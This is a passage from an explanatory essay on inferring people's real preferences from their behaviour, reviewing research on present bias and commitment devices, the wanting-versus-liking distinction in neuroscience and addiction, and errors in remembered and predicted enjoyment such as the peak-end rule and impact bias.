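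On Thursday she would give up anything worth less than 2, the difference between 5 and 3, to put Friday's treat out of reach. But she will do this only if she foresees that she would otherwise take it. Economists call her sophisticated if she foresees this, and naive if she expects to stick to her plan. Even a fairly small mistake about β can stop her from committing. If she thinks her β is 0.65, she expects to value Saturday's treat at 6.5 when Friday arrives, so she sees no need for a commitment. A learner therefore can't infer that someone is happy with how she acts just because she doesn't use a commitment device.

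### Temptations that people resist

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) models a person who may pay to remove an option she would never take, because resisting it makes her worse off. Each option has a score u for how good it looks in advance and a score v for how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest u + v. Her satisfaction is that total minus the v of the most tempting option available.

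Suppose sleep has a u of 5 and a v of 0 for the man with the phone, while videos have a u of 3 and a v of 1. He chooses sleep, by 5 to 4, but resisting the videos takes away 1 and leaves him with 4. A blocker would be worth 1 to him even though he would have gone to bed without it. If the videos had a v of 3, he would watch them, by 6 to 5, and end up with 3. The blocker would then be worth 2 to him, as much as the commitment was worth to the woman with present bias.

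In the beta-delta model, a restriction is valuable only if it changes what a person does. If the man went to bed at midnight with or without the blocker, an observer using that model would conclude that he was wasting his money. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, he could be paying to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting option available affects how hard it is to resist. *Temptation Driven Preferences*, a reply to it, argues that this approach rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For example, a man who can't tell in the afternoon whether he will crave videos or a game that night might reasonably think a phone with both is worse than a phone with either one alone, but the model's axioms don't allow this.

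### Savings, cigarettes and phones

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings. The bank offered 710 clients an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or a savings total they had chosen. Although the account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, 202 clients (28%) opened it.

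After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among everyone assigned to the offer than in a control group. The difference was about 81% of clients' initial savings, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. About half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit.

Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues had asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. If people are present-biased, some will take the smaller sum in the first case but wait for the larger in the second. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, again a borderline result, and there was little difference among men.

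The account may also have protected money from other people. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A woman who locks her savings away from her husband shows that she values what she is saving for, but she may not doubt her own self-control.

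This explanation is less plausible for smoking. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to offer 781 smokers a contract to quit. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Only 83 smokers (11%) signed. They deposited about $11 on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

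Twelve months after the offer, the researchers gave a surprise test to everyone they could find, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9% to 15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who didn't take the test. But 54 of the 83 who signed had already failed the six-month test and lost their money.

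Commitment was far more popular in an experiment on phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave a random 60% of them the option to set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise it when it ran out, though most could get extra time, often after a short wait. Of those given the option, 89% set a limit tight enough to bind, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Time on Facebook, YouTube and four other apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

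Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, though 42% would give up nothing. Participants were also slightly naive about their future use. Those who had neither limits nor payments to cut down underestimated it by about 4%, even though the survey had just told them how much they had been using their phones.

### Why is commitment so rare?

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that people rarely buy commitment devices, and that very few such products have reached the market without help from behavioural economists or their students. If present bias is common, demand for these devices should be widespread, but Laibson argues that even people who understand their present bias often have good reason not to commit.

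In his main example, a person has a chore to do, such as joining a pension plan. Each day she puts it off costs her $5. The chore takes an hour, which costs her between nothing and $40 depending on what else she has to do that day. Her β is 0.7. She could bind herself to do it tomorrow, at an average cost of $20. If she leaves the date open, she will wait for a day when the hour costs her less than about $15. Her total cost, including delay, then averages about $16 in the model, compared with about $15 for someone with no present bias. So procrastination costs her only about $1, and a fixed deadline would cost her about $4 more than leaving the date open.

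Commitment is worthwhile with some other numbers, but even a modest charge or some paperwork can wipe out the gain. This may help explain why the phone limits were popular, since they were free and, for most people, flexible. The surveys also guided participants through setting the limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect without that guidance.

Some people may end up restricted without seeking it. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people may choose organisations that have served their members well, including ones that limit their freedom. An employee who joins a firm because its older staff seem comfortably off may also be required to pay into a pension. Her choice of employer is weak evidence about whether she wanted to be made to save.

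### Contracts to go to the gym less

People also take up commitments for reasons unrelated to self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. When the number was 8, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16. Members who took the $80 outright could still have gone as often as they liked, so the usual explanation would be that those who chose the conditional payment wanted to bind themselves.

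The researchers then offered the same people a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Depending on the number, 27% to 34% chose the conditional payment. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Hardly anyone can have needed help both to go more and to go less. The researchers found that neither confusion between the two offers nor inattention explained the result. They suspect that many people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, or feel some pressure to accept it.

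The members did seem to want to exercise more, though. A member who expects to go 8 times and is content with that should value being paid an extra $1 per visit at roughly $8. If she would pay $10 for that offer, the other $2 is what she would pay for the push to go more often. By this measure, members valued each additional visit they could get themselves to make at between $1.78 and $3.00. But the measure did not predict who took the contracts. When the researchers told some members how often people like them overestimate their attendance, the measure rose and demand for the contracts fell.

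This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a one-off commitment as proof of what a person really wants, but less of a problem for the phone experiment. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants kept resetting and living with their limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used the limits most also tended to say they wanted to cut down.

Even people who want to bind themselves can choose badly. In John's *When Commitment Fails*, a bank offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments, and customers chose their own plan and the penalty for defaulting. The offer greatly increased average bank savings, but 55% of the customers defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they may have set their penalties too low.

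For example, suppose the woman with the two treats can set a penalty for taking Friday's treat, which she would pay on the spot. She picks the smallest penalty she thinks will stop her. Her true β is 0.5.

| What she thinks β is | What she expects to feel on Friday | Penalty she sets | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 for the treat, 5 for waiting | 1.1 | Waits |
| 0.55 | 6 for the treat, 5.5 for waiting | 0.6 | Takes the treat and pays |
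| 0.65 | 6 for the treat, 6.5 for waiting | None | Takes the treat |

She does worst in the middle row, where she knows herself fairly well. An observer who saw only that she signed a contract would be right that she wanted to wait, but wrong to think the contract was good for her.

### Should the plan overrule the act?

On Thursday the woman prefers to wait, but by Friday she no longer does. Many economists go by her Thursday preference. A 2026 policy brief on the phone experiment in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* uses people's long-run preferences as its standard. It counts a design feature as addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, and as merely engaging if they would want more of it.

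The main argument for this view is that people disagree with their earlier preference only in the moment. On every day before Friday, the woman ranks Saturday's treat higher. She reverses the ranking on Friday only because one of the treats is now immediate, and she wouldn't accept that as a reason on any other day. People who have lived with a restriction also tend to keep it. Owners renewed 109 of the 110 Philippine accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, rather than emptying them. Some of that may be inertia, but these clients could have withdrawn their money and knew what it was like to go without it.

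However, it is easy to be strict about a temptation that is still a day away. The woman decides on Thursday but doesn't have to go without the treat until Friday. If she would enjoy it, that enjoyment is part of her life too, although people can also crave things that give them little pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave the two treats unranked if the day of the choice counts as a frame. An analyst who wants to discard Friday's choice as a mistake needs a better reason than its timing.

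People may also know more when the time comes to act than they did when they set the restriction. In Laibson's example, she finds out only on the day how much of a burden the hour will be. The man with the blocker may learn at eleven that his brother is playing in a match on the other side of the world. The Philippine bank allowed for this by releasing savings early for a hospital bill or a death in the family.

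People can also restrict their future choices without thinking carefully. The man installed his blocker after several bad mornings, but some of the smokers signed a contract with a bank representative who had just stopped them in the street. Those smokers' decisions are much weaker evidence of a reflective preference than his.

The planning self deserves more weight when she knows what the temptation is like and renews the restriction after trying it. Even then, she may endorse most of what the acting self does. Allcott and colleagues estimate that their participants would have used social media 31% less without self-control problems. For 22% of them, the reduction would have been under ten minutes a day.

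A short delay could help distinguish a lapse from a real change of mind. In the phone experiment, some people who reached a limit had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before continuing. According to the policy brief, if temptation fades quickly, someone choosing for a few minutes from now will choose more like he would have in advance. If the man asks for more time at midnight and has lost interest by twenty past, it was probably right to block him. If he is still waiting for his brother's match to start, the blocker should let him watch.

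## Do people want what they enjoy?

A man may keep watching videos on his phone after they have stopped being much fun. Economists' models of temptation allow for this, but they don't explain why the temptation outlasts the pleasure. Some neuroscientists think that wanting a reward and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems. If they are right, a person can pursue something for years without enjoying it much.

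The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use "wanting" for the pull toward something and "liking" for the pleasure it gives. Their sense of wanting, which they also call incentive salience, is narrower than the everyday one. It makes the smell of a bakery hard to ignore, and a person can feel it for a cake she has already decided not to eat. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that experiments on rats led him and his colleagues to abandon two beliefs they had held until the late 1980s: that wanting and liking always went together, and that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Most researchers at the time shared the belief about dopamine.

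### How a rat shows pleasure

Wanting is fairly easy to measure in an animal. Researchers record whether the animal approaches a reward, how hard it works to get it and how much it consumes. Liking is harder to measure, because a rat that eats more may enjoy the food more or may only be more driven to eat.

In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren published a way round this, the taste reactivity test. Researchers run a liquid into a rat's mouth through a tube, film its face and count its reactions in slow-motion playback. Sweet liquids make rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter ones make them gape. Human babies, apes and monkeys make similar faces. Grill (2014) writes in *Ingestive Classics* that he and Norgren wanted a method that could explain changes in feeding even when an animal wouldn't approach or sample food.

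A rat's facial reactions to tastes change with what it has learned. If a rat gets sick after a sweet taste, it later gapes at that taste, but it loses this ability if surgeons disconnect the front part of its brain. So the faces seem to express some evaluation of the taste and not just a reflex, though they don't prove that the rat consciously feels anything.

### Rats that stopped eating

*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) found that rats with damaged dopamine systems stopped eating and drinking, but their reactions to tastes barely changed. However, these rats still had about 15% of their dopamine, and perhaps more in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward. That might have been enough for normal pleasure.

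Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, therefore tried to destroy more of the dopamine in rats' brains. They injected a toxin into 28 rats and reported on the 12 that ate nothing on their own for 17 days and were kept alive by tube feeding. These rats made the same faces as healthy rats when they tasted sugar or bitter quinine. They also learned to gape at a sweet taste that the researchers had paired with illness. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats, increased their signs of pleasure as it usually does. Only three of the 12 had lost 99% of their dopamine in both regions measured, so the evidence that liking needs almost no dopamine comes from very few animals.

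Extra dopamine makes mice pursue a reward more without increasing their signs of pleasure. Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that slows the removal of dopamine and leaves 70% more of it between brain cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants set off sooner than normal mice, paused less and took a more direct route. But they showed no more signs of pleasure than normal mice when they tasted sugar.

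Animals can even want something painful. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe an experiment with a rod that gave rats mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after touching it once or twice. In the experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, which feeds into the dopamine system, each time a rat encountered the rod. These rats kept coming back to touch it and would climb a barrier to reach it. Anyone who took their effort as a sign of enjoyment would have wrongly concluded that they liked being shocked.

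Liking seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids, which are chemically similar to morphine. Researchers injected an opioid drug at many points in the medial shell, a part of the rat's nucleus accumbens. The drug more than doubled the rats' signs of pleasure at sugar, but only when injected into a site of about one cubic millimetre. Injections almost everywhere in the medial shell made the rats eat more, including at a spot near the back where the drug reduced their signs of pleasure. Measuring only how much the rats ate would therefore not have located the pleasure site.

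The opioid drug also increased eating, so these experiments don't show that wanting depends on one chemical and liking on another. *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* reports that stimulating one type of dopamine-sensitive cell in the accumbens increased both wanting and liking in mice, judging by how they licked.

### Prediction errors and a salty lever

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine is mainly a learning signal. On this view it reports prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In a simple version, the animal stores a value V for each cue and updates it after each reward r:

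new V = V + α × (r − V).

The number α sets the speed of learning, and dopamine signals the part in brackets. This account explains why dopamine cells often respond more strongly to a cue than to the reward that follows. Once the animal has learned to expect the reward, only the cue surprises it.

The two accounts differ on how well behaviour indicates enjoyment. If cues attract an animal only because rewards followed them in the past, its pursuit of a cue is decent evidence that it once enjoyed the reward. If wanting also depends on the brain's current state, the animal may pursue something it has never enjoyed.

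Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall just before the researchers squirted water three times as salty as the sea into each rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar, and another signalled nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. Then the researchers injected the rats with drugs that make the body act as if it is short of sodium, a state these rats had never experienced.

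Suppose the salt lever's value was −2, the taste of salt is now worth 4, and α is 0.2. In the simple learning model, the lever stays at −2 until the rat tastes the salt again. It rises to −0.8 after one taste and becomes slightly positive after a second. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) instead adds to the learned value the natural logarithm of a number κ, which represents the animal's current state. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and adds nothing. If κ jumps to 20, it adds about 3, so the lever is worth about 1 before the rat tastes the salt again.

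The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, although no salt came with it. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase, so the change in κ must be specific to salt. Their liking changed as well. Most of them showed signs of pleasure at the lever alone, and the salt water itself later drew 40 times as many of these signs as before. Because the rats had never enjoyed salt this strong, the experiment separates wanting from *remembered* liking, but not from liking itself.

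The result rules out the simple learning model but not all learning models. A rat that remembers that the lever means salt, and now needs salt, could work out the lever's new value without tasting salt again. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a measure of bodily need to a learning model for a similar reason. Recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* fit that approach. Rats' dopamine cells normally fired less when the rats tasted salt, but after sodium loss the cells responded to salt more strongly than they had to sugar.

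Other evidence is mixed. The mutant mice needed fewer trials to learn the runway, as expected if dopamine helps learning. But a cue that brings a reward only half the time should end up with half the learned value of one that always does, and according to Terry Robinson and Berridge, rats find the unreliable cue *more* attractive. Dopamine may well contribute to both learning and wanting. The salt lever still shows that a cue can strongly attract an animal without past enjoyment.

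### Urges from a prescription

Human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, in which people lose cells that produce dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that patients short of dopamine rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about such rewards. Patients who take no medication are also less likely than other people to misuse drugs or gamble compulsively.

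Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex. Some patients take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, though they like it no more than other patients do. In one brain-imaging study of such patients, those whose brains released more dopamine after a dose reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but not liking it more. Doctors prescribe these drugs to help people move, so an existing taste for gambling probably doesn't explain most of the new urges. Many patients on the same drugs never develop these urges, and researchers don't fully understand why.

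### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction is that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive, or sensitised, in vulnerable people. The drug and its cues then trigger stronger wanting, while liking stays the same or falls. Sensitisation can last for years after someone stops taking the drug, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over.

In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In an experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often.

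Some critics say that addicted people are simply making choices, since they often resist a drug when the stakes are high enough. Robinson and Berridge accept that people can resist, but point out that they have to do it again and again. Suppose someone who has given up heroin feels ten urges a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one. Her chance of getting through a month is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An observer who sees her relapse learns very little about how much she enjoys heroin, or about whether she wants to be free of it. (The same may apply to some of the smokers who staked money on quitting and lost it.)

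Incentive-sensitization theory doesn't cover everyone who uses drugs. Only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and some people take drugs mainly for pleasure or to relieve distress. Some researchers doubt that the theory applies to opioids at all, because they think people can become addicted to opioids without the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does, but acknowledge that this is controversial. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it largely leaves out what normally holds motivation back, such as frustration.

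### Asking people about wanting and liking

People can report wanting and liking separately, as the drinkers did. *A randomized controlled trial investigating the effect of liraglutide on self-reported liking* cites an opposite case, in which people who had lost more than 5% of their weight liked food less but wanted it as much as before.

But ratings can miss changes that show up in behaviour. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to improve their chances of getting chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the arm. They rated how much they wanted each reward beforehand and how much they liked it afterwards, while sensors recorded activity in the muscles used in smiling and frowning. In the table, 100 is a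 person's strongest grip.

| Drug | Average effort for milk | Average effort for a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 80 | 76 |
| Dopamine blocker | 75 | 78 |
| Opioid blocker | 74 | 74 |

Both drugs reduced people's effort to get the milk, but neither changed the ratings of wanting or liking. Only the opioid blocker seemed to make people smile less at the rewards they liked most, and that result was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

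People who rate how much they want some milk may be estimating how much they will enjoy it. The cocaine users' answers also suggest that people can want something without being aware of it, and if so, no questionnaire could measure that wanting.

Human drug trials don't reproduce the animal results very well either. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, an opioid blocker reduced wanting but not liking, and a dopamine blocker had no robust effect on behaviour. So the evidence that wanting and liking can diverge in people is better than the evidence about which chemicals are responsible.

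### When pursuit is good evidence of enjoyment

Wanting and liking usually rise and fall together, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes, and addiction is the best-known exception. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect wanting and liking to go together. Genes that specify rewards can make an animal both seek them and feel good when it gets them, which is more efficient than specifying each response separately. So if a woman goes back to the same restaurant every month, a learner can reasonably guess that she enjoys the food.

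That guess is much weaker when a cue prompts the behaviour. Suppose a commuter buys a cinnamon bun whenever he walks past the station bakery, but never thinks of one at weekends. His colleague looks up which bakeries open on Sundays and cycles to one. Her trips are better evidence of enjoyment than his more frequent purchases. They still aren't conclusive, because a vivid mental picture can also trigger wanting, and addicted people can be very resourceful in getting drugs.

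A learner could check by observing what the commuter does without the cue. If his train starts leaving from a platform on the other side of the station and he never seeks out a bun again, the smell was probably the main reason he wanted one. Making the alternatives equally easy to get may also help. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments in which changes to dopamine altered how hard animals would work for a preferred food, but not which food they chose when both were freely available. If people are similar, a choice between a bun and an apple on the same plate is a better guide to liking than how far someone will walk for a bun.

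Each video on the man's phone cues him to watch the next, so his fourteenth of the night is weak evidence that he is enjoying himself. The evidence would be stronger if he turned off autoplay and notifications and still sat down after dinner to watch a particular series. But his watching so many doesn't show that he dislikes them, and his sister could ask him halfway through one whether he is enjoying it.

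## Can people predict and remember what they enjoy?

The sister of the man with the phone could ask him at dinner how much he expects to enjoy his videos, halfway through one how much he is enjoying it, and at breakfast how much he enjoyed the evening. His answers may not agree. When he decides whether to watch again tonight, he can rely only on his memories and expectations, so an error in either can lead him to choose something he won't enjoy.

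In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) use "predicted utility" for the enjoyment a person expects from an experience, "instant utility" for how they feel at a given moment during it, and "remembered utility" for how they judge it afterwards. Instant and remembered utility both measure experienced utility, the quality of an experience, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice.

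Their example of the difference is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the left gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is as likely to use that toaster as the other. His choices show that he is indifferent between the two, even though his gasps show that he has a reason to prefer the one on the right. Most people remember an electric shock, but subtler errors of memory could mislead them in the same way.

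### Adding up the moments

To say which of two experiences was worse, an observer needs a single number for each. The obvious method, called temporal integration, is to multiply each momentary rating by how long it lasted and add up the results. Pain rated 8 for one minute totals 8, while pain rated 8 for one minute and then 5 for half a minute totals 10.5.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that three assumptions, plus a technical one about continuity, justify a sum of this kind. The first is that adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad doesn't change the value of the whole experience. The second is that improving any moment never makes the whole worse. The third is that replacing part of an experience with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

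These assumptions don't quite justify adding up the ratings themselves, because the numbers might not be evenly spaced. If a pain of 8 is really three times as bad as a pain of 4, then a minute at 8 is worse than two minutes at 4, though both total 8. The observer has to convert the ratings to a scale v, with v(0) = 0, before adding them:

total utility = v(first rating) × its duration + v(second rating) × its duration + …

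Anyone who adds up raw ratings is also assuming that equal steps on the scale mark equal differences in feeling.

A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, so its value seems to depend on what came before. This appears to challenge the assumption about replacing parts, but Kahneman and colleagues answer that a tired walker will rate the walk lower as it happens, so the sum of the ratings already reflects the tennis.

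Kahneman and colleagues' sum also ignores order, so a holiday that starts badly and keeps improving gets the same total as one with the same hours in reverse. Someone who cares how a holiday unfolds, as well as how each hour feels, will reject this. They offer the sum for cases where somebody has already judged that the quality of the experience is the right standard, and they don't claim that experience is all that matters. That standard is reasonable for a dental appointment but not for the donor who gives up holidays for famine relief.

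### The peak and the end

According to the peak-end rule, a person's later judgment of an episode is close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, rather than the sum of how they felt throughout. How long the episode lasted has little or no effect, a pattern known as duration neglect.

| Episode | Total pain | Average over time | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
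| 8 for one minute | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 for one minute, then 5 for half a minute | 10.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 5 for half a minute, then 8 for one minute | 10.5 | 7 | 8 |

The second episode contains all the pain of the first, followed by more, yet the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as milder.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose to repeat a painful episode that lasted longer but ended less painfully. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree, which still left it unpleasant. Half the students had the longer trial first. All of them expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two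 to repeat.

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial. Students were more likely to choose it if the ending had felt milder. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second version, without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge when choosing. After comparing the two durations, one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Practice may not help much either. In a similar experiment with unpleasant noises, people preferred ten loud seconds followed by four quieter ones to the ten loud seconds alone, and this pattern persisted over ten decisions.

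Duration neglect also appears in hospitals. *Back to Bentham?* describes a study of patients in Toronto who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average and ranged from four minutes to over an hour. Patients' later ratings of the total pain correlated 0.67 with the average of peak and end discomfort, but only 0.03 with duration.

The evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that the peak and the end are special. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found that duration had practically no effect on people's overall judgments of an experience. The peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with those judgments, but the plain average of all the moments correlated about as strongly. In the table above, adding the milder half-minute at the end also lowers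 the plain average, so a preference for the longer episode doesn't prove that people ignore everything except the peak and the end.

### Is it a mistake to choose more pain?

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice of the longer trial a mistake. None mentioned any advantage of that trial, and many wrongly said that its water had been less cold at the worst moment. The researchers also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. When people compare descriptions of a short trial and a long one, they almost always pick the short one.

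However, people live with their memories, sometimes for years, and may reasonably want good ones. Temporal integration can allow for this by including later recollection in the total. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, for example, treat a safari and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it as one extended outcome. In the table, the extra half-minute adds 2.5 to the total pain. If a milder memory reduced discomfort by one point for more than two and a half minutes of later recollection, the longer episode would be better overall. But nothing suggests that the students considered this, and few people spend long remembering a cold hand.

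Memories of a medical examination matter more, because they may affect whether the patient comes back. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The added time was uncomfortable but hurt less than most of what came before.

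| | Ordinary | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory was small but clear. The difference in return rates could easily have been due to chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found. So it is uncertain whether the extra discomfort led any patients to return.

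Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then remember the whole episode as less bad. Asking the patient doesn't settle it, because the answer may depend on when the patient is asked. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that many who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. We usually trust people who have tried both options, but here they are judging from a memory that leaves out duration. A patient who reads an accurate description is probably a better judge of the amount of pain. If researchers could show that a gentler ending leads more people to return for screening, a doctor could tell patients so and let them decide whether the extra pain was worth it.

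### Memories of an ordinary month

Most of these experiments involved brief episodes in which people could only endure or watch. Memories of everyday life seem to be more accurate. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, studied 1,889 people in Germany and Poland who reported how happy they felt at four or five random times a day for four weeks. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "In general, I feel happy."

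The average of a person's momentary ratings predicted this answer far better than their best or last moment did, with weights of 0.52, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively in the same statistical model. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their average rating over the four weeks, the best and last moments had no detectable effect on the estimates, although the best day still did. A learner can therefore reduce the error by asking a more specific question. However, each person had rated their feelings about 70 times, which may have helped them remember the month more accurately.

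People also remembered feeling happier than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more anxious, by 0.67 to 1.2 standard deviations depending on the question.

### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. A common error is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect us (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). Someone who overestimates the pleasure of a new car, for example, might be better off spending the money on something else.

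Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, reported six studies in which people overestimated how long a bad event would upset them. The events included a romantic break-up, an election defeat, rejection by an employer and, for academics, failing to get tenure (a permanent post).

Wilson and Gilbert attribute part of the bias to focalism, which means thinking too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. A football fan who imagines her team winning an important game forgets the deadline at work, the car that needs fixing and the friends coming to stay.

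Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of the error in predictions about bad events to people overlooking their own ability to cope. People are good at explaining away bad news but don't expect to do it. Suppose a woman applies for two jobs. At one firm a single rude manager turns her down, and at the other a panel of ten votes unanimously against her. She can easily tell herself that the manager was a fool, but it is harder to believe that all ten panel members were. Gilbert and colleagues found that people predicted equally lasting distress whether or not they were likely to explain the bad news away.

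### Did the question inflate the error?

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that the wording of the question accounts for part of the apparent error in people's predictions. When a researcher asks a sports fan how happy she will be a week after her team wins, she may think the question is about how she will feel about the win, but a week later the researcher asks how happy she is in general.

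Suppose she feels 9 out of 10 when she thinks about the win, which she does a tenth of the time, and 6 otherwise. Her average for the week is 6.3. If she predicted 9, she was right about how she would feel when thinking about the win, but she overestimated her average by 2.7 points.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, used a faulty classification, miscoded some of the studies they included, and pooled conditions designed to have opposite effects. But the dispute is mainly about whether people overestimate how strong a feeling will be at first. According to the reply, Levine and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how long it will last.

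Some further evidence supports this division. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports preliminary findings by Lench and Levine that people overestimated how often and for how long they would feel an emotion. They predicted its intensity far more accurately, if anything underestimating it slightly. People are better still at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* finds no notable errors in those predictions.

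For someone deciding what to buy, though, the general question is often what matters. If the fan buys a season ticket because she expects her weeks to be a 9 and they turn out to be a 6.3, she bought it on a mistaken prediction, even though she was right about how she would feel while thinking about football.

Studies may also report larger errors than people make when predicting their feelings in everyday life. Dore (2016), who examined people's predictions of their feelings about the September 11 attacks, notes that researchers have paid far more attention to what makes forecasts wrong than to what makes them right.

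### When a forecast is good enough

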